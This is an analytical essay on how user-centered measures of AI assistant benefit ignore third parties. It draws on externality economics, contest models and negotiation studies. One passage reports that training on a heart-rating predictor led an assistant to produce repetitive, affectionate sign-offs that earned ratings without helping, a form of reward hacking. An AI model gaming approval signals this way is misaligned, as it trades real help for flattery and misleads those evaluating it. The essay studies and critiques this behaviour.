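# Effects on third parties missing from user-centered measures of AI benefit

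## What do user-centered measures of benefit record, and whom do they leave out?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write, advise and carry out tasks on request. To find out whether an assistant does any good, companies and researchers mostly look to the user, the person who made the request. They check whether the user liked the answer, whether the task got done, or whether the user was better off two weeks later. Measures that come only from the user are user-centered measures of benefit. But a lot of the help people ask for also affects third parties, such as a landlord who has to answer a letter the assistant helped write, or a friend who hears its medical advice second-hand. The help can leave a third party worse off even when every user-centered measure improves.

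Suppose a tenant wants her deposit back and complains to a housing ombudsman, a public office that settles such disputes. On her own, she would spend two hours writing one page. With an AI assistant, she spends half an hour and sends six pages with eleven grounds of complaint, each with a citation, some of them irrelevant. A caseworker has to read all of it, and the letting agent has to answer it.

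| Person | Minutes without the assistant | Minutes with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant (the user) | 120 | 30 | 90 saved |
| Caseworker | 20 | 70 | 50 extra |
| Letting agent (the opposing party) | 60 | 180 | 120 extra |
| All three | 200 | 280 | 80 extra |

The tenant gains time, but the total across everyone in the table is a loss of 80 minutes. No measure in common use would show the table's last three rows. The figures are invented and count only time; evidence on real complaints comes later. If the agent had no right to the deposit, one may feel that he deserved to lose three hours. The next section discusses when someone else's loss should count against the help.

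### Four measures, applied to the letter

The quickest measure is the rating a user leaves on the spot, such as a thumbs up or a star. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works at Meta, whose chatbot lets people attach a heart to an answer. Other candidate signals were the thumb, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user came back the next day. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, and the team took that as a sign that hearts track satisfaction. Our tenant might well leave a heart because her letter sounds like a lawyer wrote it, but she has not sent it yet.

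Task success measures whether the assistant did what the user asked. A human or automatic checker can confirm that the letter names the right flat, states the sum and demands a refund, whether or not the tenant is pleased. This makes task success a more reliable measure than the heart rating. The letter passes even at six pages, because the tenant never asked for brevity.

Later satisfaction is the same user's opinion once they know the outcome, and it can differ a good deal from their first opinion. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 online participants shop with the help of a chatbot that could look up product features the shoppers could not see. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot right after deciding, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, then rated the chatbot again and chose to keep or return the purchase.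 Some shoppers used a model trained on immediate feedback, which they rated 3.74 out of 5 on average at first and 2.65 after learning the outcome, with a regret rate of 0.64. Others used a model trained on feedback given after a simulated outcome, which they rated 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 0.23. The first ratings alone would slightly favor the model with the higher regret rate.

Measures can also track the user's later outcomes instead of their opinion of the assistant. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter, such as their health, with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants reported their well-being right after the conversation and again two weeks later, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. Three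 quarters of those who had the discussion reported following the advice, but their well-being was no better for it. Measuring the tenant's outcomes would mean checking whether she got the deposit back and whether the dispute left her better off.

Each successive measure corrects for a mistake the user might make. She may give a heart to a letter that merely sounds good. A later rating records her disappointment, and the outcome shows what she failed to notice or preferred not to admit. The measures thus move from approval to realized benefit, meaning how much better off the user actually is. That progress is worth having, but the measures still leave out any effect on the caseworker.

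Liang and colleagues define "true utility" only in terms of the shopper's outcome. A shopper who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys something that fails the requirement scores −1. Otherwise the score is the lowest price at which the requirement could have been met, divided by the price the shopper paid, so someone who pays $400 when a $300 model would have done scores 0.75. The formula leaves out effects on the shopkeeper and on anyone who lives with the shopper. This is sensible for a shopping experiment, but it becomes a problem when people apply the same kind of definition to letters, negotiations and job applications.

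User-centered measures can capture some losses to third parties, because those losses sometimes affect the user too. A kind tenant who learned that the letter an AI helped her write had burdened a caseworker would think less of the help and later rate it lower. Third parties may also react in ways the user notices. An irritated caseworker may answer slowly, and a friend who acted on bad second-hand advice may say so. But the first route works only if the user finds out and minds, and the second only if the third party can do something about the loss. Together they cover friends, colleagues and regular customers reasonably well, a stranger in a public office badly, and a rival applicant who never learns why he lost the job not at all.

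Even research on users' relationships tends to collect data only from the users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 participants spent three weeks either discussing personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or in a control group without one. People normally prefer to get advice from friends and family, and this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group. The effect is small, and the evidence is one-sided because it comes from the participants' own reports. Finding out whether their friends lost something or were relieved would require asking the friends.

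### Who the third parties are

Most third parties fall into four groups, based on their relation to the user. A counterpart is the person on the other side of the user's negotiation or dispute, like the letting agent. A rival competes with the user for the same job, place or rank. A recipient must read, check, answer or act on what the user sends, like the caseworker. A bystander is anyone else the help affects, such as the next complainant, whose file waits while the caseworker reads six pages. One person can belong to two groups. The letting agent is a counterpart because he stands to lose the deposit, and a recipient because he has to reply.

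dU is the change in the user's welfare that the help causes, and dT is the change in a third party's welfare. In the invented case, with minutes standing in for welfare, dU is +90, dT is −50 for the caseworker and −120 for the agent, and the sum is −80. A user-centered measure is an estimate of dU, sometimes a poor one. Improving it gives a better estimate of dU but still leaves out dT.

Both changes need a baseline, which is easy to get wrong. The baseline in the table is that the tenant would have complained even without the assistant. If she would have given up instead, all 70 minutes of the caseworker's time belong in dT, not just 50, and the tenant's gain is a complaint she would not otherwise have made rather than 90 minutes saved. That complaint could be worth much more to her than 90 minutes.

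Economists call an effect like dT an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines an externality in the usual way, as an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect and that the people causing it do not fully bear. One of its examples, which is close to the letter, is that content is now cheap to produce while the costs of verifying and correcting it shift to users, platforms and public institutions. The ombudsman pays the caseworker's salary, with no contribution from the tenant or the company behind the assistant.

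### How ratings become the objective

Developers use user-centered measures to train assistants as well as to evaluate them, so omitting effects on third parties can change how assistants behave as well as how we judge them. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant so that the reward model scores its answers highly. The score becomes, in practice, the assistant's objective. It can reflect anything that influenced the raters' choices, but it leaves out factors that didn't, unless they correlate with something that did.

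Han and colleagues at Meta trained a model on a million answers from real conversations to predict whether an answer would receive a heart. They then used that prediction to train the assistant, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety. At the larger of the two weights they tried for the prediction, the rate of hearts in a live test rose by 28%. The assistant's tone also became bubblier, and optimizing too hard for hearts produced repetitive, affectionate sign-offs that earned hearts without helping anyone.

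The safety score could capture some effects on third parties. Han and colleagues trained theirs on expert judgments of safety violations, including requests with harmful intent, so a letter threatening to burn down the agent's office would presumably score badly. A polite six-page letter contains no violation, so the score would miss any burden it puts on the agent. The heart model sometimes marked down correct refusals, because users seldom reward an assistant for refusing. It can therefore penalize a refusal that protects someone outside the conversation.

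It helps to put a second letter beside the first. Say the assistant could also have written one page with the three good grounds, which would have taken the tenant 35 minutes because she had to choose among the grounds. Then dU is +85. Say it costs the caseworker 10 extra minutes and the agent 20, so dT adds up to −30 and the total is +55. By any measure taken from the tenant's time, however accurate, the six pages win, 90 to 85. Train on that measure and the assistant learns to write the six pages. The five minutes that decide it are the only difference between the letters that the training signal contains, and the 140 minutes that the short letter would have spared other people do not enter the comparison. (How they might enter is a later topic.)

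### An assistant for one person

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, trace the omission past the choice of rating to the format of the training data. That format has slots for the developer's standing instructions, the user and the assistant. It has only one user slot, so when several people talk to the same assistant, current interfaces put all their names and messages into it. Training then teaches the model one way of responding and typically reduces preferences to a single number. Yang and colleagues would replace that number with a weighted sum, with one term for each person the assistant serves. The sum would still leave out the caseworker, because every term belongs to someone who gives the assistant instructions and she has never opened a conversation with it.

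Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call the general pattern the single-user assumption. Information and authority are organized around one primary user, and the assistant remembers that user's habits, adapts to their preferences and plans around their goals. Their review of 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026, collects 118 distinct cases in which such an assistant involved someone else and a risk resulted. Most of the people involved were using the same assistant (56 of 123 entries) or were on the receiving end of messages and actions that passed through it (41). Another 23 entries concern people who never dealt with the assistant directly, such as those whose private details were in the user's mailbox or whose voices a microphone picked up. A remedy had been built or tested for 32 of the 118 cases.

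Those counts describe what researchers have written about, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading them as rates of harm. Their review also included a study only if someone other than the user took part in the assistant's operation or was a source of information for it. That rule leaves out an applicant who loses a job to someone who used an assistant to write a better letter. The review is therefore good evidence that assistants are built around one person, but it contains almost nothing about rivals, who may be among the people with the most to lose.

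Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the argument about objectives most directly in *Position*. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that serves users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. They argue that nearly every optimization loop runs on per-user satisfaction or engagement, and that under today's objective "effects on other people, shared facts, and group-level patterns remain mostly invisible." Their proposed mode would add constraints for harms to others, but the measurements they suggest are follow-ups with users weeks later and established questionnaires on life satisfaction. These would considerably improve the estimate of dU but would not cover effects on the caseworker.

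An assistant can take the user's side without doing wrong, as a lawyer or a good friend does. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a study led from Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) accept that the idea of an assistant allows some partiality towards the user. They object to disproportionate partiality, and they list favouring the user at society's expense among the ways an assistant can go wrong. Telling whether that is happening requires at least a rough estimate of dT.

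That estimate will not always be negative. *Rethinking Optimization* (2025) points out that externalities can be benefits as well as drawbacks, and that an optimization's objective function leaves out both. Chen and colleagues looked for risks and did not assess benefits, so their 118 cases cannot show how the two compare. If the tenant had been about to send four rambling handwritten pages, an assistant that turned them into one clear page with the dates in order would have saved time for both the tenant and the caseworker. A user-centered measure would not count the caseworker's saved time either.

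## When should someone else's loss count against the help?

The tenant's six-page letter took up 50 minutes of a caseworker's time and 120 minutes of a letting agent's. Adding the two figures treats both losses alike, which is doubtful because the tenant was in a dispute with the agent and wanted him to lose. People often ask for help getting something that someone else wants, such as money that an employer would rather keep or a job that other applicants are also seeking. If every loss to someone else counted against the help, an assistant could hardly help anyone compete, but ignoring all such losses would mean ignoring the caseworker's lost time too.

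### Mill on competition

John Stuart Mill discussed people who lose out in competition in the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Only damage to other people's interests can justify society in interfering with what someone does, but such damage does not always justify it.
2. People with a legitimate aim often cannot avoid causing others loss, or taking something that others reasonably hoped to get. Whoever succeeds in a competitive examination or an overcrowded profession gains from the rivals' wasted exertion and disappointment.
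3. Mankind in general does better when people pursue their aims without being put off by losses of this sort.
4. So disappointed competitors have no right, legal or moral, to protection from them. Society should step in only when the winner used means that the general interest forbids, namely fraud, treachery or force.

Mill accepts that the losers lose something. He calls their exertion wasted, and he says that some of these conflicts come from bad social institutions. But he denies that the losers have a valid complaint against the winner. Someone who agrees with him can still say that a contest wastes effort and ought to work differently, even though nobody does wrong by trying to win it.

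The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Mill supports here only by "common admission." The premise concerns consequences, so it can be true of one contest and false of another. An examination that picks out good doctors benefits their future patients, which gives everyone a reason to accept the disappointment of those who fail. If AI assistants wrote all the answers, the examination might no longer pick out good doctors, and that reason would be gone.

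Mill also writes, "Whatever it is permitted to do, it must be permitted to advise to do," though he is discussing conduct that concerns only the person advised. If the rule extends to fair competition, which Mill also permits, then anyone may help an applicant write a better letter. He has doubts about advisers who make a living by promoting what society considers an evil, such as the keepers of gambling houses. These doubts hardly apply to AI companies that profit from helping applicants, because applying for a job is not an evil. A harder difficulty is that Mill is asking when society may interfere. An assistant that suggests a shorter letter does not restrict anyone's liberty, so his argument gives it no reason to withhold the suggestion.

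### Losses that are someone else's gain

Economists reached a similar conclusion by comparing what one person loses with what another gains. Suppose a translator who uses an assistant offers to do a $400 job for $300, and a rival without one has to match the offer to keep her client. The rival loses $100 and her client gains $100. Arthur Pigou made this point in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) against writers who wanted to count the fall in value of old machinery as a cost of inventing better machinery. He argued that customers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices. If those losses counted as a cost of the invention, railway companies should have compensated the canals.

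Pigou contrasted this with cases in which one person, while serving a paying customer, burdens other people who cannot claim compensation. For example, a factory spoils a residential street, or cars wear out a road, and no one else gains what the neighbors lose. If the AI company provides the service and the tenant is its customer, the caseworker is in the position of the neighbors.

Economists took decades to separate the two kinds of loss cleanly. Maurice Lagueux's *Learning from the debate on externalities* follows the argument from Pigou through Knight, Viner, and Ellis and Fellner. Economists came to call effects that pass through prices pecuniary externalities and effects that bypass the market technological ones. Only the technological kind counted as a genuine externality, because a higher price paid by one person is income for another and uses up nothing. By Scitovsky's *Two Concepts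 of External Economies* (1954), the test was whether an effect was direct, meaning that it operated outside the market, which included factory smoke but not a rival's lower price.

Lagueux argues that "externality" has always been a name for whatever economists' picture of the market leaves out, so its meaning changes when the picture does. This matters here because people use assistants to compete for many things that have no price. When one student takes the last place on a course from another, nobody pays less for anything. The loss resembles the translator's in that somebody else gets the place and the number of places stays the same. But without a price, nothing guarantees that the winner gains as much as the loser loses.

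Some of these prizes are positional goods, a term from Fred Hirsch's *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods whose value depends on how their owner stands relative to other people. Pigou had earlier noticed something similar in the motorist who loved his car because it was the newest model and got scarcely any pleasure from it once a better one appeared. A grade that goes only to the top tenth of a class is positional in a stricter sense. An assistant can help every student write a better essay, but it cannot increase the number of students who get that grade.

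### Why a transfer can still waste effort

A transfer gives one person exactly what another loses, so it leaves the total unchanged. The effort people put into winning or preventing it does reduce the total. A stolen radio still works, for example, but the thief's time and the resources that went into the owner's locks are used up. Pigou found the same waste in lawful business. When two firms spend equally on advertising to win each other's customers, they end up where they would have been if neither had advertised, minus the money they spent. He also held that intelligence devoted to bargaining produces nothing for the community as a whole.

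Economists often study this with a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock. As *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) defines it, several people compete for one prize, and each person's chance of winning is their share of everything the contestants produce. In the simplest version, what each person produces is just their effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100 to each of two people, the user and a rival. The user puts in x units of effort at a cost of a per unit, and the rival puts in y units at a cost of b per unit. On average the user can expect

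100 · x/(x + y) − a·x

One more unit of effort raises the user's chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it is worth 100·y/(x + y)². The user keeps adding effort until the next unit is worth only what it costs, and the rival does the same:

100·y/(x + y)² = a  and  100·x/(x + y)² = b

Dividing one condition by the other gives a·x = b·y, so the two always spend the same amount, even when effort is cheaper for one of them. It follows that the user's chance of winning, p, is b/(a + b). Multiplying the user's condition by x shows that the amount each spends is 100·p·(1 − p). Subtracting that from the expected prize, 100·p, leaves

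expected gain = 100·p²

and the same formula gives the rival's gain, with the rival's own chance in place of p.

Without an assistant, both people's cost of effort is 1. Each has a half chance of winning and spends 25, for an expected gain of 25. If an assistant halves the cost of effort for the user alone, the user's chance rises to 1/(0.5 + 1), or two thirds, and the user's expected gain rises to 44.4. The rival's chance falls to a third and the rival's expected gain to 11.1. If the rival gets the assistant too, both costs are 0.5, and each again has a half chance of winning and an expected gain of 25.

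| Who has the assistant | User's expected gain | Rival's expected gain | Spent by both together | Effort produced by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| The user only | 44.4 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 66.7 |
| Both | 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

*Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a formula for contests of this kind in which the prize is worth more to some people than to others. The formula can be used to check the total in the table, because halving someone's costs has the same effect on their choices as doubling the value of their prize. With prizes worth 200 and 100, it gives efforts of 44.4 and 22.2, which add up to the table's 66.7. The solution is unique, so the contestants could not settle into another pattern in which the assistant did more good.

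A trial that gave the assistant to one contestant in each of many separate contests, and compared these users with people in contests without it, would correctly measure a gain of 19.4 per user. But giving it to both contestants would produce a combined gain of zero, not twice as much (38.9). A trial that compared users with their own rivals would be even more misleading, because it would show a difference of 33.3.

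In this model, helping only one contestant leaves the two better off by 5.6 in total, since the user gains 19.4 and the rival loses 13.9 (figures are rounded). The total rises because the lopsided contest discourages both of them a little, so they spend less competing for the prize. Most of the user's gain is still a transfer from the rival. The more lasting problem comes when everyone has the help. Contestants then spend as much as they did without it but produce twice as much of whatever the contest requires, such as pages that someone has to read.

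The model also explains why people would pay for help that leaves everyone where they started. Suppose the assistant costs 10. If the rival doesn't have it, buying it raises the user's payoff from 25 to 34.4. If the rival does have it, buying it raises the payoff from 11.1 to 15. Each therefore buys it whatever the other does, and both end up with 15 instead of 25. Meng (2026) calls this an "arms-race externality" in *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary and purely theoretical paper. In Meng's model, employers judge workers against average output, which rises as more people use AI, so each worker has a reason to keep up even though everyone would prefer less use of AI. The harm to workers in that model is mainly a gradual loss of their own skills.

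This does not mean an assistant should refuse to help with contests. Refusing one user while the rival still has help would take that user from 25 to 11.1 and give the rival an extra 19.4. Pigou thought that agreements among competitors could reduce the waste in advertising, and noted that doctors and barristers already had such agreements. Similarly, whoever runs the contest could change its rules, for instance by limiting the length of applications.

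The figures depend on the assumptions. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* also covers contests in which extra effort brings diminishing returns. If output grows only with the square root of effort, each person can expect 37.5 without the assistant. Someone who alone has the assistant gains about 9, and that gain again disappears when both have it. A more serious problem is the assumption that effort has no value to anyone except as a way of winning. Students who study harder for an exam learn something even if their rank stays the same, and a company that runs a design contest gets better designs.

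### Five classes of loss

Based on these arguments, losses to third parties could be sorted into five classes. A single piece of help can cause several kinds of loss at once, so it is better to divide the loss among the classes than to assign all of it to one.

A transfer does not by itself count against the help, because someone else has what the loser lost. The transfer may still be good or bad, depending on who the two people are, but showing that takes a further argument.

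Effort wasted in a contest counts against the help, since nobody gets it back. It is hard to blame on one user, because each contestant's effort makes sense given what the others are doing. A user-centered measure records part of the waste, because users notice their own wasted hours, but it leaves out the hours their rivals waste in response.

A signal is an act that takes effort and from which other people infer ability or seriousness. An assistant can make a signal less informative by reducing the effort. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, of whom 20 badly want it. A letter tailored to the employer takes three hours, so only those 20 write one, and an employer who picks from the tailored letters is sure to hire someone keen. With an assistant, the letter takes ten minutes and all 100 people send one. An employer who goes by the letters now has a one in five chance of hiring someone keen.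 Each keen applicant's chance of getting the job drops from 5% to 1%, which is a transfer to the other 80. The employer's loss of information is not a transfer, because nobody else gains that information. The keen applicants also save almost three hours each, or about 57 hours in all. Whether the change is bad overall depends on how much a keen employee is worth, and on whether the three-hour letter had been screening out people who were just as keen but had children to look after.

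Imposed work is the reading, checking and answering that a user's message requires of someone else. It counts against the help to the extent that it exceeds the work needed to deal with the matter properly. An ombudsman's caseworker is employed to read complaints, so the time needed to understand a sound one does not count.

The last class covers wrongs, where the help deceives someone or breaches one of their rights, such as confidentiality. The fraud, treachery and force that Mill listed belong here. A wrong counts even if the user gains more than the victim loses. Pigou objected to deception in trade for reasons that did not depend on rights. He argued that it profits the seller without producing anything, and that it usually does further damage by leading people to make and buy more of the wrong goods. He thought deliberately withholding relevant information was less clearly unfair than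 publishing something false. An assistant helping to sell a used car will often face that borderline case.

### Trying the classes on four requests

| Request | Transfer | Wasted effort | Degraded signal | Imposed work | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary negotiation | The raise | Extra rounds over the same sum | A well-researched request says less about the worker's other options | Longer emails for the manager to answer | Inventing a rival offer |
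| Take-home exam graded on a curve | The top grade | Polishing that changes nobody's rank | The grade says less about what the student knows | Longer answers to mark | Using the assistant where the rules forbid it |
| Job application | The job | Rewriting letters to keep up with other applicants | A tailored letter no longer implies interest | More letters to read | Inventing experience |
| Valid but long complaint | None, if the money was already owed | Each side answering the other's padding | Length and citations no longer suggest a serious case | Irrelevant grounds to check | Citing a law that does not exist |

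Most of the employer's loss in the salary negotiation is a transfer, and the classes give no reason to hold back. Negotiating over several things at once can also benefit both sides, so Pigou would go too far in saying that the arguing produces nothing. If the worker would happily take a smaller raise in return for working from home on Fridays, and the employer barely minds, an assistant that finds this out leaves both better off. Experiments on bargaining are needed to measure how often assistants do so and how much the other side loses when they don't.

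The exam is harder to classify, because that depends on the rules and on what the student does with the help. If an assistant explains a proof until the student understands it and she then overtakes a classmate, the help has caused a transfer, but she has also learned the proof, and everyone in the class could do the same without loss. If the assistant writes the proof and the rules allow that, she may overtake the same classmate while learning nothing, and the grade becomes less informative for everyone who relies on it. If the rules forbid it, she has deceived the examiner and broken an agreement that her classmates kept. A measure based on her grade would be the same in all three cases.

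The job application falls into every class, and the largest losses may be ones that no single applicant causes. One more polished letter barely changes what an employer can learn from letters, but thousands of them might make letters useless. Determining how far this has happened requires evidence on hiring.

Comparing the tenant's six-page complaint with the one-page version separates the time needed to resolve it from the extra work it imposed. If the complaint is valid, the caseworker and the agent needed to spend the time the short letter would have taken. The six pages took the caseworker 40 minutes longer than that and the agent 100 minutes longer. Those extra minutes are imposed work, and they count against the help even though the tenant was right about the deposit.

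### Two objections to the sorting

One objection is that neutrality about transfers favors whoever is already ahead. Suppose the user in the earlier contest writes in a second language, so that effort costs her 2 per unit and the rival 1. Without an assistant, she can expect 11.1 and the rival 44.4. An assistant that halves only her cost brings both to 25. She gains 13.9 and the rival loses 19.4, so the total falls by 5.6, because both put in more effort when the contest is more even. On a simple sum the help did harm, but most people would think the new contest fairer if the job doesn't call for fluent writing. Pigou himself held that economic welfare depends on distribution in favor of the poor as well as on the size of the total. So the sum of gains and losses cannot settle whether a transfer is desirable.

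How far this objection applies depends on who gets the help and how much it does for them. If both contestants get an assistant that halves their costs, her handicap stays at 11.1 against 44.4. The gap closes only if the assistant does more for the weaker writer or if only the weaker writer has it. The objection is also weaker where the handicap is relevant to the prize. If the job is editing English prose, an assistant that hides the difference between the two applicants harms the employer.

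Another objection is that some losers had no claim to what they lost. An agent who keeps a deposit he owes is worse off when the tenant wins it back, but the money was never his. The natural fix is to measure a third party's loss against what they were entitled to, not what they had. The deposit then doesn't count as a loss, and neither does the time the agent needs to answer a fair complaint that his own conduct made necessary. It is less clear that he deserves the extra 100 minutes spent on irrelevant citations, and the caseworker, who had no part in keeping the deposit, certainly doesn't deserve her extra 40 minutes.

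This repair is right in principle but easy to abuse, because almost everyone in a dispute believes the other side has no claim. The assistant hears one account, from the person with the most to gain, and ombudsmen exist because such accounts are unreliable. An assistant that discounted the agent's losses whenever the tenant sounded aggrieved would discount nearly all of them. The padding in her letter is easier to judge, because grounds that don't bear on the deposit waste the caseworker's time whoever is right. An assistant can leave them out without hearing from the agent.

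## What happens to the other side when one negotiator has AI help?

An AI assistant that helps a worker negotiate a salary may get them a better deal at the employer's expense, or it may find one that is better for both sides, and the worker is pleased in both cases.

### Dividing the surplus and enlarging it

Suppose a worker would take a job for anything above $40,000 a year and the employer would pay up to $50,000. The $10,000 difference is the surplus, the amount the two together gain from making a deal. The salary only determines how they split it. Working from home on Fridays is worth $4,000 a year to the worker and costs the employer $1,000, so any deal that includes it has a surplus of $13,000.

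| Outcome | Worker's gain | Employer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant: $45,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Assistant wins a higher salary: $48,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Assistant trades salary for Fridays: $43,000 and Fridays at home | $7,000 | $6,000 | $13,000 |
| Assistant gets both: $47,000 and Fridays at home | $11,000 | $2,000 | $13,000 |
| Assistant pushes too hard and talks fail | $0 | $0 | $0 |

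Measured by the worker's gain, a $48,000 salary is $1,000 better than trading salary for Fridays at home. But the higher salary costs the employer $3,000, while the trade leaves the employer $1,000 better off. The worker can also gain $8,000 without hard bargaining, because $44,000 with Fridays at home is worth as much to her as $48,000 without them, and it leaves the employer with the original $5,000.

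In the fourth row, the surplus grows but the employer gets less. The employer receives (1 − s)·S, where S is the surplus and s is the worker's share. If the employer got $5,000 of a $10,000 surplus, raising S to $13,000 helps the employer only if the worker takes less than $8,000, or about 62%. So larger joint gains in an experiment are not enough to show that the counterpart gained.

The extra salary is only a transfer, but the failed talks count against the help, since nobody gets what both sides lost.

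### Strong and weak agents in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the company let AI agents haggle over its employees' belongings. The agents acted on the employees' behalf instead of only advising them. Sixty-nine volunteers from the San Francisco office each got $100 to spend. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they liked to bargain, and their answers shaped each agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings in the office chat program, made offers and closed deals without checking back with anyone.

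Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Nobody outside the research team knew that the models differed. One of the all-Opus runs was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

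The same items were on offer in every run, so Anthropic could compare the prices they sold for under different agents. On average, an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. The average price was $20.05 and the median was $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus agent and $38 with a Haiku agent. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

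If bargaining alone explains the $2.68 gap, it is a loss to the buyer. But Anthropic notes that which deals went through was not random, so part of the gap may come from Opus agents being better at finding the person who most wanted the item. A seller who finds a keener buyer gets a higher price and also increases the total surplus. The study does not show how much of the gap comes from this. Because the real run used only Opus, nobody actually lost money by having the weaker agent.

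A simulation without human participants points the same way. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models bargain over the prices of real products, including cars and houses, where only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Compared with deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, buyers with weaker models paid 1 to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models took in 7 to 14% less. The two sides negotiated only the price, so the design ruled out any gain that both could share.

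Better models do not always get more from the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side valued. The agents used it accurately in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. In the simulated supply chains of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), one side could wait longer than the other, and theory predicted a split close to 90–10 in its favor. Buyers got about 40% of the surplus when the seller was the more patient side and 71% when the buyer was, so the weaker side got far more than predicted in both cases.

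An unaided person may fare worse than these weaker agents. *PieArena* (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had taken a semester of negotiation classes. An ordinary counterpart's loss could therefore be larger than the gap between Opus and Haiku, though a model negotiating on its own is not the same as a person negotiating with its advice.

### Why the participants did not notice

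Before revealing which of the four runs was real, Anthropic surveyed participants on the results of all four. Participants rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. People were 0.217 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, but chance would often produce a gap that size (p = 0.378).

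The fairness question is unusual because it asks users about the other side as well, but it still missed the price gap, for several plausible reasons. A seller who would have accepted $30 for a broken bike and gets $38 has no obvious complaint, since the $65 price appears only in another run. Participants were also looking at whole bundles of purchases and sales, in which a few dollars on one item mattered less than whether the bundle included a snowboard. The scale could also hide unfair deals. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, a set of deals that cheated buyers half the time and sellers the other half would average 4, the same as a set of fair ones.

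The sample was also small. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them ranked the Opus bundle higher. At least 20 would have had to for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. That may well be right, but the answers also fit a mild preference for Opus that the sample was too small to establish.

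The participants were also volunteers at an AI company, trading small things with colleagues. One told Claude that he wanted "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." Strangers with more money at stake might bargain harder and check prices more carefully.

Some participants told their agents to lowball, but this made no significant difference to the prices they paid or received. *Agentic Interactions* (2025), by Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra, found that instructions mattered much more. People wrote the instructions for buyers' and sellers' agents, and the results varied at least as widely as in bargaining between humans, depending on who had written the instructions. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), calls the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency". Differences in this skill may be another source of unequal deals, even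 when both sides use the same model.

### When there is more than a price to settle

In the salary example, both sides gained because they could also negotiate over Fridays. *When AI Joins the Table*, a paper describing a dataset, reports an experiment in which both sides could also gain. In 2024, 120 senior executives negotiated several issues at once in the sale of a law library. A language model helped the buyer, the seller, both or neither, with 15 negotiations for each case. When both had help, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than when neither did, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%.

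With help on one side only, assisted buyers did 48.2% better than their counterparts and assisted sellers 40.6% better. Comparing users with their own opponents is misleading here, as it was in the two-person contest, because the gap doesn't show whether the counterpart lost anything. Suppose each side gets 100 when neither has help. If an assisted buyer does 48% better than the seller, the result could be 148 against 100, with no loss to the seller, or about 119 against 81, with the buyer's whole gain coming from the seller. Telling these apart requires comparing the unassisted sellers with sellers in negotiations where nobody had help. With 15 negotiations in each case, even the 84.4% is a rough figure.

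Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Choose Your Agent*. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade colored chips. Each player knew what a chip of each color was worth to them but not what it was worth to the others. Players took turns proposing a swap, say seven red chips for three green, which the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one was chosen at random to make the trade. After nine turns, everyone kept what they had gained. Trading creates value because players value the same chips differently. Moving a green chip from someone who values it at 10 cents to someone who values it at 50 adds 40 cents to the total, and the number of red chips given in return determines how the two players split that gain.

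Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Google model. An Advisor suggested a move that the player could change. A Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided at each turn whether to use the help, and the other players couldn't see what they decided.

When asked which they would want next time, 44% of players chose the Advisor and 19% the Delegate. But only the Delegate seemed to raise the group's total, from 0.537 of the maximum possible to about 0.62. In Delegate games, players who never let it make an offer ended up with 0.218 of the maximum each. That was 21.6% more than players got in games without AI (0.179) and slightly more than players who used the Delegate got (0.201).

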